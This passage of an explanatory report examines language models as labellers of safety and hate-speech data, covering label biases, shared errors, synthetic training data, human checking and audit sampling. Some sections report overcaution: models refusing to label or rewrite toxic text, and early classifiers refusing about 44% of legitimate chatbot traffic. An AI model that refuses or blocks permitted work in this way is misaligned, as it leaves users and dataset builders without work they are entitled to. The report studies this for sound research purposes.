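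However, the two prompts differed in other ways. The single-question prompt counted opposition to "immigration policies" as anti-immigrant, whereas the second question in the two-question prompt asked how the comment portrays people. The two-question prompt also asked for a short reason with each answer. Some of the improvement may come from a clearer definition or from asking for reasons, and the study can't separate these effects.

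The wording mattered most when labels were scarce. With 3,800 labels, the two-question version scored 0.018 to 0.050 higher in macro-F1 than the single question. With the full set, the two versions differed by at most 0.021, and the single question scored higher on german-bert.

### Errors that the overall score hides

People confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled hostile. Given the shares of comments that people and GPT-5.2 each labelled hostile, this implies that GPT-5.2 also missed about a quarter of the comments that people considered hostile. Most of these comments had only one human reader, so some of the apparent mistakes must be the reader's.

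The disagreements clustered by topic. People called 33% of the comments about border control hostile, while the models called 78% to 96% of them hostile, depending on the model and the prompt. These percentages rest on 51 comments, but every model labeled more of them hostile than people did. The guidelines may partly explain this, because they list demands for stricter borders among the signs of a negative portrayal. A model that applied this literally would flag comments that people excused. If the models did so, some of their labels are correct under the written policy, and the people departed from it.

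Classifiers trained on the models' labels showed the same tendency. The share of their false alarms that came from comments about border control was four to five times the topic's share of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for classifiers trained on human labels. Yet removing these comments from the test set changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004, because there were only about 11 of them. A team that looked only at the overall score would not notice that its classifier was flagging legitimate political speech.

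A language model and people can also label similar numbers of comments hostile while disagreeing about which ones are. Of 38 comments about Islam, GPT-5.2 labeled 24 hostile and people labeled 25 hostile, but they disagreed on half of the 38. GPT-5.2 missed 10 of the 25 that people had flagged.

Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2% to 14% of a classifier's errors came with more than 90% confidence. The share was 11% to 30% with the full set of GPT-5.2 labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. A moderation team that rereads only verdicts with a confidence of 90% or less would miss these high-confidence errors.

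The researchers attribute the extra confidence to the models' labels, but the larger training set could itself have made the classifiers more confident, since there were 24,774 model labels and only 3,800 human ones. The crowdworkers' differing standards probably also contributed, because inconsistent labels pull a classifier's probabilities towards the middle. A classifier trained on one model's consistent labels doesn't learn that people would disagree about an item.

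### What the filter discarded

The gold comments all came from the 25,974 that passed the filter, so the filter's mistakes could not lower any score in the study. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of the hostile comments in a pool, and the classifier catches 75% of the hostile comments in the filtered test set. The team will report a recall of 75%, but if the classifier misses all the hostile comments that the filter removed, its recall on the whole pool is 0.8 × 75% = 60%.

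The TikTok team checked the filter by giving 500 of the 251,928 discarded comments to GPT-5.2, which found no reference to immigration in any of them. This suggests that the filter makes few obvious mistakes. But it is most likely to miss indirect references, such as a new nickname for refugees, and a second language model may miss them too. Even if GPT-5.2 made no mistakes, the discarded comments could still include about 1,500 relevant ones, because the sample was so small.

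The researchers acknowledge that a human check would be stronger. It would also be one of the project's least distressing tasks, because nearly all of the 500 comments would be about something else.

### Refusals

GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments without refusing any, but other models sometimes refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how chatbots turn down requests, used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. On five of the examples meant to test the judge, the provider's content filter returned a refusal instead of a verdict. These included requests about violent crime and weapons.

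Models seem to refuse to rewrite harmful text more often than they refuse to judge it. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models by asking them to rewrite hateful or toxic posts in inoffensive language. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the dataset, and were highest on HateXplain, whose posts name many ethnic, religious and other groups.

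Models also refuse some topics more than others. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of material based on Wikipedia articles, mostly about American politicians. DeepSeek's refusals clustered around subjects sensitive in China. GPT-5 refused only 1.2%, so refusals may be less of a problem with newer models.

Even a low refusal rate can distort a dataset if the team drops the refused items. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are harmful, and a model refuses to label 30 of those and 9 of the rest. The refusal rate is only 3.9%, but the dataset loses 30% of its harmful examples. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) removed refusals before analysing how models edit social media posts, some of them hateful, which was reasonable for a study of editing. A team building a safety classifier should instead count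 refusals by topic and send the refused items to another model or to a person.

### Reacting to the wording

A language model that reads whole sentences should do better than a keyword rule, but it can still react to surface features, including some that few people would think to check. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared model labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single crowdworker flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

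Haiku flagged far more comments overall than the crowd did, which explains part of the gap. But when the researchers made each model flag only as many comments as the crowd did, all seven models still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more uses of "you" at least three times as often as those with none. Haiku also showed the bias on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, though not in conversations with chatbots.

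Haiku mislabeled slightly more than half of the non-toxic comments that used "you" four or more times, so a classifier trained on these labels would probably learn the same mistake.

One version of Haiku mistook direct address for hostility. Replies address someone more often than opening comments do, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising as a discussion went deeper, while labels from Google's Gemma and from the crowd showed it falling slightly. Overall agreement with people would not reveal this bias, because Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Gemma did, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26.

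Dialect raises a similar problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research from 2019 in which classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. The bias was already in the human labels, and annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when they were told the likely dialect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models, which score replies when developers train a chatbot, were about 4% less accurate on African American Language than on mainstream English. Reward models don't label safety data, so this is only weak evidence of how model labellers behave. These findings also don't show how often a model misses an insult written in dialect.

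Implied abuse is hard for both people and models to classify. One TikTok comment combined a familiar line about taking people as they are with an emoji and the word *Leitkultur*, a loaded term for the culture that immigrants should adopt. The sarcasm could have been aimed at either side. Classifiers trained on human, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labels all misread it the same way, with at least 88% confidence.

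Kath and colleagues cite a comparison in which older models trained to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, labelled too little text abusive, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2's chat version, which had also had safety training, labelled too much. Qwen3.5 behaved like the second group. In 26 of its 29 disagreements with the TikTok study's expert, Qwen3.5 labelled the comment hostile and the expert did not. The expert noted that it often treated vague comments as being about immigrants, or criticism of a policy as contempt for people.

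### The same model in training and testing

None of these biases show up in testing if the same model labels both the training data and the test data. A classifier that had learned Haiku's oversensitivity to "you" would be scored as correct when it flagged harmless comments, and one that correctly let those comments through would be scored as missing toxic ones.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes the same problem for language models that grade other models' answers. The grader inflates scores when it is related to the model that wrote the graded model's training data.

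*Protect* shows how this can happen. The numbers of texts and images that Gemini 2.5 Pro re-judged exactly match the training and test sets combined, so one model shaped both the labels that the Protect classifier learned from and the labels it was tested against. The researchers checked samples of Gemini's changes, but when they compared Protect with GPT-4.1 and other models, any model that disagreed with Gemini on a borderline text would have lost a point even if it was right. The comparison therefore favours Protect, although Protect may well be the better classifier.

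Labels from two sources can also share errors. *DT-Guard* used the language model GLM-5.1 to relabel its data and kept every item on which the old and new labels matched. Where they differed, GLM-5.1 judged the item three more times. Experts saw an item only if all three verdicts went against the old label, and items with split verdicts became "borderline" cases. If an earlier model had labelled a harmless question harmful and GLM-5.1 made the same mistake, nobody would have read the question.

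Using a different company's model for the test labels removes some of these errors, but not the ones that models share, such as the overreaction to "you". The TikTok study took its gold labels from people, which avoided most of the problem. A model still influenced which comments those people saw, because GPT-5.2's single-question labels determined the mix of likely hostile and harmless comments in the sample.

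### Writing examples from a policy

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn mainly from text that a model wrote. The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids acquiring restricted chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues generate the training data in several steps:

1. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests that cover both lists. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
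2. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, so that each appears in many forms.
4. A model that has read descriptions of known tricks for getting past safeguards writes further attacks.
5. The team adds ordinary harmless requests, which it collected from contractors and not from users' conversations.

Each generated example takes its label from the instruction that produced it, so nobody has to read the example to label it. The label is wrong if the model didn't do what the instruction asked, as happened with most of the GPT-3 paraphrases that got past Redwood's classifier.

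The first Constitutional Classifiers stopped determined attackers but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers say they put robustness first when designing the classifiers and setting their cut-offs. They then lengthened the list of permitted content, varied the examples more and reset the cut-offs, and the refusal rate under the same policy fell to about 1.7%. A version limited to chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. It also blocked 95% of a set of artificial attacks, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone.

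*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that also builds on synthetic data and flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. These are strong results for classifiers whose training examples hardly anyone had read.

However, a low flag rate on real traffic mostly measures false alarms. At a rate of 0.05%, the classifier flags 500 out of a million conversations. If 10 of the million were serious attempts to build a weapon, the total would barely change whether the classifier caught all 10 or none. Anthropic estimates recall in other ways, including by paying people to attack the system. These attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the first version without finding a trick that worked on every forbidden question. They write like people rather than like a language model, but they know they are facing a classifier and may not write like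 ordinary users.

### Milder and more repetitive than real abuse

Anthropic could use a model without safety training, but many teams have to use ordinary chatbots. Kath and colleagues cite research in which such models often censored toxic expressions when explaining why a text was harmful, which removed the words a classifier needed to learn. They cite another study in which chatbots were reluctant to write certain kinds of abuse. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which describes a generator of toxic training text, suggests that safety training is why examples from ordinary language models improved hate speech detection less.

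Removing the safety training doesn't fully solve this. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, altered several models to stop them refusing, then had them rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. The models' output was repetitive: the most common swearword from one model appeared more than 15,000 times, compared with about 6,000 times for the most common one in the human data. The number of different insults was closer, at 367 for that model and 390 for people.

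Pletenev and colleagues trained other models to clean up toxic text. Those trained on synthetic examples scored up to about a third lower on a combined measure than those trained on human examples. The largest drops came from training on toxic versions of film reviews, which differ from the test sentences in more than their insults. When the synthetic examples started from the same sentences as the human ones, the score fell by only 5% to 11%. These models also rewrote text rather than classifying it, and a narrow vocabulary may harm classifiers more or less than it harmed them.

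Better prompts can widen the vocabulary of synthetic data. *PersonaHate* (2026) had a model write hate speech in the voices of different invented people. A sample of 5,000 of these texts contained 25,129 distinct words, compared with 13,593 in a sample of the same size from an earlier synthetic dataset. Part of the increase comes from length, since the reported ratios imply that the new texts were about 60% longer. Both datasets are synthetic, so the comparison doesn't measure how close either comes to what people write.

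### What real traffic would reveal

HaloGuard acknowledges that generated prompts tend to be too clean, too explicit and too uniform, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it will be in use. To counter this, it gives the generator real prompts to imitate in length, tone and vocabulary. For each kind of harm, the generator writes a harmful request and a harmless one in the same style, so the classifier can't use style to tell them apart. But the real prompts it imitates exclude low-quality ones, which real users often send.

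A synthetic test set also has the same gaps as the policy it is generated from. HaloGuard's policy has 2,940 subcategories, and the generator writes examples for each. If the list omits a kind of harm, the training data and any test generated the same way will omit it too, so the score can't reveal the gap. HaloGuard's builders did test their classifier on public benchmarks, some of which contain real conversations. Those benchmarks show how it handles the harms that other teams had thought of by the time they collected the data.

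The proportion of harmful examples is usually unrealistic as well. About 35% of HaloGuard's records are harmful. On public benchmarks, its smaller version flags 90.5% of harmful prompts and 4.3% of harmless ones. If 35% of prompts were harmful, 92% of its flags would be correct. If only 1% were harmful, about 18% of its flags would be correct, and most of the people it blocked would have done nothing wrong. A team can't tell which figure is closer for its own users without estimating how much of their traffic is harmful.

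Reading a random sample of real traffic would help with all of this and involve little exposure to harmful text, because most of what people send to a chatbot is harmless. But for the same reason, a small sample might contain no examples of the rare harms the classifier is supposed to catch.

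## Having people check a model's labels

Many teams have a model label everything and ask people to check only some of the labels. In the usual version, which *ACT as Human* (2025) describes, a verifier scores how likely each label is to be correct, and people relabel a subset chosen by score. If the team picks the wrong items, people read harmful material only to confirm labels that were already correct. If people can see the model's label, they may approve it without much thought.

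### Choosing the items

Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, compared several ways of choosing which of a small language model's labels people should check. On GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together, toxic comments are often dismissive or condescending, which makes them harder to recognise than open abuse. People had already labelled 898 conversations, 202 of them as toxic, so the researchers could see which of the model's labels were wrong.

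In one method, the model rates its confidence in each label from 0 to 10, and people check the labels with low ratings. In another, people check the conversations that a second model labels differently. The researchers' own method uses a validator, a small statistical model trained to predict which labels are wrong. The language model scores each conversation on eight traits, such as personal hostility, escalation and signs of agreement. The validator learns which combinations of scores tend to accompany mistakes, without using the text itself.

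| How the items were chosen | Sent to people | Errors caught | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low stated confidence | 15 (1.7%) | 14% (6 of 42) | 36 |
| Second model disagreed | 87 (9.7%) | 5% (4 of 78) | 74 |
| Validator using the eight scores | 80 (8.9%) | 69% (54 of 78) | 24 |
| Validator using only the label and stated confidence | 101 (11.2%) | 57% (24 of 42) | 18 |

The error counts are calculated from the percentages in the study. Stated confidence was poor at identifying errors because the model gave high ratings even when it was wrong. Sending people every item it rated below 7 would not have caught any errors. In the study of hostility towards immigrants, the classifiers trained on model labels were also often confident when they were wrong.

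Checking the 87 conversations where the two models disagreed would have found fewer errors than checking 87 at random, which would have included about 10% of them. With a yes-or-no label, one of two disagreeing models must be right, and the second model was right in only 4 of the 87 cases, so people would mostly have been reading its mistakes.

A stronger second model might do better, but it could also share more of the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of accounting reports, people reviewed only the items on which three models disagreed, not the 11,161 on which they agreed. Any error that all three models shared would have stayed in the data.

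The validator caught 69% of errors and stated confidence caught 14%, but the validator's advantage is smaller than that gap because the two methods started with different labels. The confidence ratings came from a different prompt, whose labels contained only 42 errors, compared with 78 for the validator. If readers correct every error they are sent, 36 errors remain with the confidence method and 24 with the main validator. The simpler validator in the last row would leave only 18, but people would have to read 21 more conversations. A team choosing between methods should compare the errors left, since a method can catch a large share of errors because it started with more of them.

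The validator can also be set to flag more. At the most sensitive setting that Rahman and colleagues tested, it caught 86% of the errors, but people would have had to read about 160 conversations, twice as many as before.

A classifier's confidence is more useful when the classifier was trained on human labels. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TikTok's system for labelling training videos. The system accepts a label when the predicted probability of a violation is very high or very low, and sends the rest of the videos to people. The team sets the cut-offs so that the labels are at least as good overall as purely human ones. This reduced human labour by 85% for inappropriate promotions and 52% for clickbait, but by only 27% for sexually suggestive videos, the most sensitive of the three categories. The system also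 depended on extensive earlier human labelling, because its classifiers learned from one to five million human-labelled videos per category.

### The errors that nobody reads

Rahman and colleagues then applied their method to 124,757 new conversations. The validator flagged 1,874 of them (1.5%), which two of the researchers read in about 16 hours. They changed 169 of the flagged labels (9%), 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. In the test, 68% of the flagged labels were wrong. The difference is probably mainly because toxicity was much rarer in the new data, at under 1% of conversations compared with 22%. But the readers also saw the model's label and explanation, so they may have approved some labels that were wrong.

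An error that the validator doesn't flag stays in the dataset. To estimate how many remained, the researchers checked 5,000 unflagged conversations and found 11 errors, which implies about 129 among all the unflagged ones. People therefore corrected 169 of roughly 298 errors, or 57%.

The study puts the accuracy of the finished labels at 99.9%, but a program that called every conversation non-toxic would be about 99% accurate. About 100 toxic conversations, around a tenth of all the toxic ones, probably still have a "non-toxic" label, which is more informative than the overall accuracy. This estimate is based on only four missed conversations in a sample of 4,800, and the study's margin of error runs from about 30 to 260.

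Even that range could be too low, because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that annotators missed a larger share of positive items when those items were rarer. In one experiment, 10% of items were positive and individuals missed more than half of them, so taking a majority vote among more people didn't help. In the GitHub check, the readers again worked from the model's labels, and they judged fewer than 0.1% of the conversations labelled non-toxic to be toxic.

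The check also required reading more conversations than the corrections did (5,000 compared with 1,874). However, only about 200 of the 5,000 were toxic, so the check added little exposure to harmful text. How large such a sample needs to be depends on how rare the errors are.

A validator trained on human labels can't replace human labelling, because it learns the mistakes that one model makes under one policy, and both the model and the policy can change. TikTok's guidelines often change monthly. The GitHub validator also relies on scores from the same model whose labels it checks. If that model doesn't recognise a coded insult, it will probably score the conversation as calm, and the validator is then unlikely to flag it.

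Only human labels can reveal such blind spots. When Rahman and colleagues tried the method on 314 older conversations, the validator flagged 10 of the model's 17 errors. The researchers knew about the other seven because people had already labelled every conversation.

### What a suggested label does to the reader

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a pre-registered experiment to measure how strongly a language model's suggestions influence annotators. They had 410 crowdworkers make more than 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts about health and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, and annotators chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt without help. In other groups, five people labelled each excerpt with the model's suggested labels either listed under the text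 or already highlighted on the form.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save annotators time, but they did make them more confident. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each labelling question without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed which labels annotators chose. Of the labels GPT-4 suggested, 40% were chosen by a majority of annotators who hadn't seen the suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% when annotators could see them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The number of excerpts labeled as showing people basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19.

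Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human labels. The average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. For one theme, health education and support, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. A team that tests a model against labels its annotators chose after seeing the model's suggestions can therefore get an inflated score, even when five people have looked at every item.

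The experiment had no independent set of correct answers, so some of the changes may have been improvements. With 20 themes to consider, an unaided annotator can easily forget one. An annotator choosing between "harmful" and "safe" has less to forget, so suggestions might have a weaker effect on safety data. The excerpts also weren't harmful, and expert annotators might have resisted the suggestions more.

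But people also miss errors when there is a correct answer to find. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes how clerks checked the 1965 census. They could see the code the first clerk had given each answer. In one sample, the checks removed 53% of the errors in an easy category, a person's relationship to the head of the household, and 34% in a hard one, the person's industry. Statistics Sweden later switched mostly to independent checks, which were slower and more expensive but found more errors.

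In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. They noticed 82% of the garbled numbers, but only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the task's rules to spot. Many safety labels similarly depend on a written policy, so checkers may miss errors in applying that policy most often.

People also rejected fewer figures when they had to correct each one they rejected. They missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy didn't fall. A labelling form that asks for a reason only when someone rejects the model's label probably has a similar effect, and asking for a reason either way would remove the incentive to agree. Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't help. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, which suggests that a team should not rely only on people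 who favour the model to audit its labels.

*DOCKET* (2026), which covers public comments on proposed US regulations, reports that a checker upheld 97 of 102 model labels. It states that this was not a blind re-annotation, because the checker saw the labels. Such a check is good evidence that few labels were obviously wrong, but it doesn't measure how often a person would have chosen the same labels without seeing the model's.

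### Judging before seeing the model's label

The simplest protection against anchoring is to hide the model's label until the reader has recorded their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined X-rays of dogs with the help of an AI tool. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers afterwards. Anchoring was minimal for life-threatening findings, so readers may also be less prone to it when they check the most serious harms in a safety dataset.

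Answering first has a drawback when the model is good. The AI in this study was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who ignored it also missed some good advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same problem in earlier research on experts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether answering first protects people from a model's errors or makes them stick to their own.

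This stubbornness matters little when the team is measuring label errors, because the team wants a verdict that doesn't depend on the model. It matters more when the team is correcting the labels. The team can then keep the blind verdict and have someone else resolve the cases where it differs from the model's label.

Blind judgement doesn't increase the number of items each person reads, but it may increase the time they spend reading. The radiologists took about as long either way, but Statistics Sweden's independent checks were slower than the ones they replaced. If hiding the model's label raised the time per item from 30 to 45 seconds, 500 items would take a little over six hours instead of a little over four. Some teams try blind judgement and then drop it. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of emotion labels, two annotators worked for a while without seeing the model's answers,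 and then the team went back to showing them.

Teams can also help readers without giving them the answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when it showed its label, explanation and confidence, and relied on it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A similar tool for safety labels could show only the relevant policy paragraph or the meaning of a slang term.

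### Hiding some of the suggestions

A team that wants to keep showing suggestions can measure how much they influence people by hiding them on a random share of items. This builds into ordinary labelling work a small version of the comparison Schroeder and colleagues needed to discover the effect, which included a group without suggestions.

Suppose readers agree with the model on 95% of items when they see its label and on 85% when they don't. Seeing the labels raised agreement by about 10 percentage points, so the team should use the 85% figure to estimate how reliable the labels are. The comparison doesn't show whether people judge better with or without the labels, because a label can correct an oversight as well as mislead. Hiding labels doesn't expose anyone to more items, since people would have read them anyway. The team has to choose the items at random, because hiding labels only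 on easy items would make the model look more reliable than it is.

### Planting items with known labels

Another way to check the readers is to mix in items whose correct label the team already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using from a few tens to a hundred of them. They should have answers that nobody would dispute and look like the rest of the data, with each kind of item in the same proportion.

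Easy check questions catch careless annotators but may not reveal anchoring on suggested labels. Schroeder and colleagues included check questions that nearly everyone had agreed on in a trial. Annotators failed about 12% of them, whether or not they saw suggestions (the difference was not significant), even though the suggestions strongly influenced their other answers.

A better test for anchoring is to attach a wrong suggestion to an item with a known label. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check them. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments.

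A team that has measured both rates with planted items can use them to correct the result of an audit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the readers perform like these experts. They will reject 22 of the wrong labels (44%) and 95 of the correct ones (10%), so the audit will show that 11.7% of labels are wrong when the true figure is 5%. The team can recover the true figure from the two rates: (11.7 − 10) / (44 − 10) = 5%. With rates this poor, a small error in measuring either one would change the answer considerably.

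Planting items is the only one of these remedies that makes people read harmful material without producing any new labels. If ten readers each get 50 planted items and half of those are harmful, that adds 250 readings of harmful text. The team can reduce this by planting harmless items with a suggested label of "harmful", which cause no distress, and by using mild examples for the rest. It still needs some harmful items to test whether readers approve a "safe" label on harmful text, which is often the more dangerous mistake. A few extra harmful items may also keep readers alert. In the rare-event experiments, people missed fewer positives when positives were more common, but they also raised more false alarms.

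### Settling disagreements

When a reader and the model disagree, someone has to choose the final label. *Peerify* (2026), a study of claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, used a good method for this. Two models labelled 800 claims and disagreed on 320. A person then saw both labels in random order, without being told which model had produced which, and could reject both. Hiding the source stops the adjudicator from simply siding with the one they trust more. But nobody adjudicated the 480 claims on which the models agreed, so an audit would be safer if it compared the model's labels with those of a person who hadn't seen them.

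Adjudication adds a second reading of only the disputed items. If people read 500 items and disagree with the model on 15% of them, someone has to read 75 items again. Chen and colleagues report that TikTok does this for videos its model is unsure about. If the first person disagrees with the model, a second person looks at the video and the majority decides.

A majority can still be wrong. Lyberg cites tests of occupation coding in which the majority's code was wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. He also describes how two coders who apply only the main rule can outvote a third who knows the exception. Safety policies have many exceptions, such as allowing a news report to quote a threat, so the adjudicator should base the decision on the policy and record the reason, instead of just adding a third vote.

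### Fewer people reading harder material

Chen and colleagues say that letting a model handle the confident cases reduces annotators' exposure to distressing material. That is probably true of their total exposure, but it may not be true for each person. Suppose ten people were going to split 10,000 items, 500 of them harmful, so that each would see 50 harmful items. If a model labels everything and sends people only 600 items, 300 of them harmful, total exposure to harmful items falls by 40%. But if the team keeps only one reader, because 600 items is about one person's work, that person sees six times as many harmful items as before, and half of what they read is harmful.

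How upsetting the remaining items are depends on how the team chooses them. People who reread everything the model labels harmful see the worst material in the dataset, while people who read only the items it labels with low confidence may never see the most blatant material. The GitHub validator relied mostly on escalation and subtle criticism and hardly at all on open hostility, so the people checking its labels probably read more ambiguous arguments than vicious ones. Ambiguous items take longer to judge, though, and leave the reader fewer easy decisions in between.

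The team can avoid much of this by keeping all ten readers and shortening their shifts, which would leave each with 30 harmful items. Mixing in the unflagged items that the team has to check anyway would also reduce the share of harmful material in what each person reads. A daily cap should count harmful items separately, because a 50-item limit that was comfortable when two or three items were harmful may now include 25 harmful ones, since the model has taken over the easy items.

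## How many items people need to read

A team can estimate how many of a dataset's labels are wrong by having people read a random sample, and a few hundred items are often enough. The sample size needed depends mostly on how rare the errors are and how many separate estimates the team wants, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

### Measuring an error rate

The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth that comes from the luck of the draw. For an error rate *p*, estimated from *n* random items out of *N*, it follows from a formula in *Chapter 3 Stratification*, part of an online textbook on survey sampling:

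standard error = √[(1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/n]

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The dataset's size, N, affects the standard error only through the term 1 − n/N, where n is the number of items people read. This term stays close to 1 unless they read a large share of the dataset. If 5% of labels are wrong and people read 600 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.69 percentage points for a dataset of 10,000 items and 1.74 points for one of 100,000 or 10 million.

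The size of the sample matters much more, but with diminishing returns. Halving the margin of error takes four times as much reading, so the margin is 3.5 points with 150 items and 0.9 with 2,400. WildGuard's audit of 500 training items was therefore large enough for an overall figure, even though it covered at most one item in 170. If the team drew the items at random, the 92% agreement on requests has a margin of about 2.4 points.

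The formula fails when people find no errors, because it then gives a standard error of zero. The rule of three covers this case. If *n* random items contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, if people find no errors in 300 items, the rate is below about 1%, because if 1% of labels were wrong, 300 random items would all be correct only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). To show that the rate is below 0.1%, people need to read 3,000 items and find no errors.

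Reading a random sample lets a team estimate the error rate, but it corrects few of the errors. If 3,600 of 100,000 labels are wrong, 600 random items contain about 22 of those errors, and correcting them leaves more than 99% in place. To find 95% of the errors this way, people would have to read about 95,000 items. Targeted review finds more errors per item read, but it can't measure the overall rate. It makes sense to measure the rate first, since the result helps the team decide whether correcting the labels is worth exposing people to more harmful data.

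### An audit of 100,000 labels

Suppose a model has labelled 20,000 of 100,000 items harmful and 80,000 safe. The team treats the two groups as strata and draws 300 random items from each.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items in the dataset | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Items read | 300 | 300 |
| Errors found | 30 (10%) | 6 (2%) |
| Estimated errors in the dataset | 2,000 | 1,600 |
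| Standard error of that estimate | 346 | 647 |
| Truly harmful items read | 270 | 6 |

The estimated total is 3,600 errors, or 3.6% of the dataset. Dividing the 36 errors found by the 600 items read would give 6%, which is too high because people read a much larger share of the error-prone stratum. The standard errors combine as √(346² + 647²) ≈ 734 items, so the 95% interval runs from about 2,160 to 5,040 errors, or 2.2% to 5.0%.

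The audit also gives the two error rates that a developer needs to adjust a classifier's cut-off. The model labels an estimated 1,600 of 19,600 harmful items as safe (about 8%) and 2,000 of 80,400 safe items as harmful (about 2.5%). If the errors are random within each class, a classifier trained on these labels needs a cut-off of about 0.47 to match a cut-off of 0.5 on correct labels.

The estimate of missed harm is the least certain part because it is based on six errors. Using a method suited to such small counts gives an estimated error rate of about 0.7% to 4.3% among items labelled safe, so 600 to 3,400 harmful items could be mislabelled as safe.

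### Reading less harmful material for the same precision

Moving some of the reading in this audit from items labelled harmful to items labelled safe reduces both exposure to harmful content and uncertainty, because the harmful stratum accounts for nearly all the exposure and the safe stratum for most of the uncertainty. *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (Wright, 2016) gives a formula for how much each additional item reduces the variance (the square of the standard error). By that formula, the 300th item from the safe stratum reduced the variance about 3.5 times as much as the 300th from the harmful stratum.

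The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that a team gets the smallest standard error from a fixed number of items by sampling each stratum in proportion to its size times its spread. For an error rate p, the spread is √[p(1 − p)]. This gives 20,000 × 0.30 = 6,000 for the harmful stratum and 80,000 × 0.14 = 11,200 for the safe one, so the 600 items split into 209 and 391. The standard error falls from about 734 to 702, and readers see about 196 harmful items instead of 276.

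Neyman's rule treats all items as equally costly to read. When costs differ, the general rule is:

sample from a stratum ∝ size × spread / √(cost per item)

Survey statisticians usually measure cost in money, and SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* documents a software version of this approach. A safety team can measure exposure instead, for example by counting each harmless item as 1 unit and each harmful item as 10. An average item then counts as 9.1 units in the harmful stratum, where 90% of items are truly harmful, and 1.18 units in the safe stratum. The table compares this weighting with four others.

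| How the team splits the reading | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe | Standard error | Harmful items read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally | 300 | 300 | 734 | 276 |
| By Neyman's rule | 209 | 391 | 702 | 196 |
| In proportion to stratum size | 120 | 480 | 749 | 118 |
| Harmful items cost ten times as much | 112 | 580 | 733 | 112 |
| Only harmful items cost anything | 86 | 1,071 | 732 | 99 |

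Counting a harmful item as ten harmless ones gives the same precision as the equal split with 59% less exposure to harmful items, but people have to read 92 more items overall. Counting harmless items as nothing goes too far, since people would read another 465 items to avoid 13 harmful ones. The proportional split does almost as well as the more elaborate ones and doesn't require estimates of spread or of the burden of reading each item. According to *Chapter 3 Stratification*, Neyman's rule usually improves only slightly on the proportional split, so statisticians use the proportional split more often.

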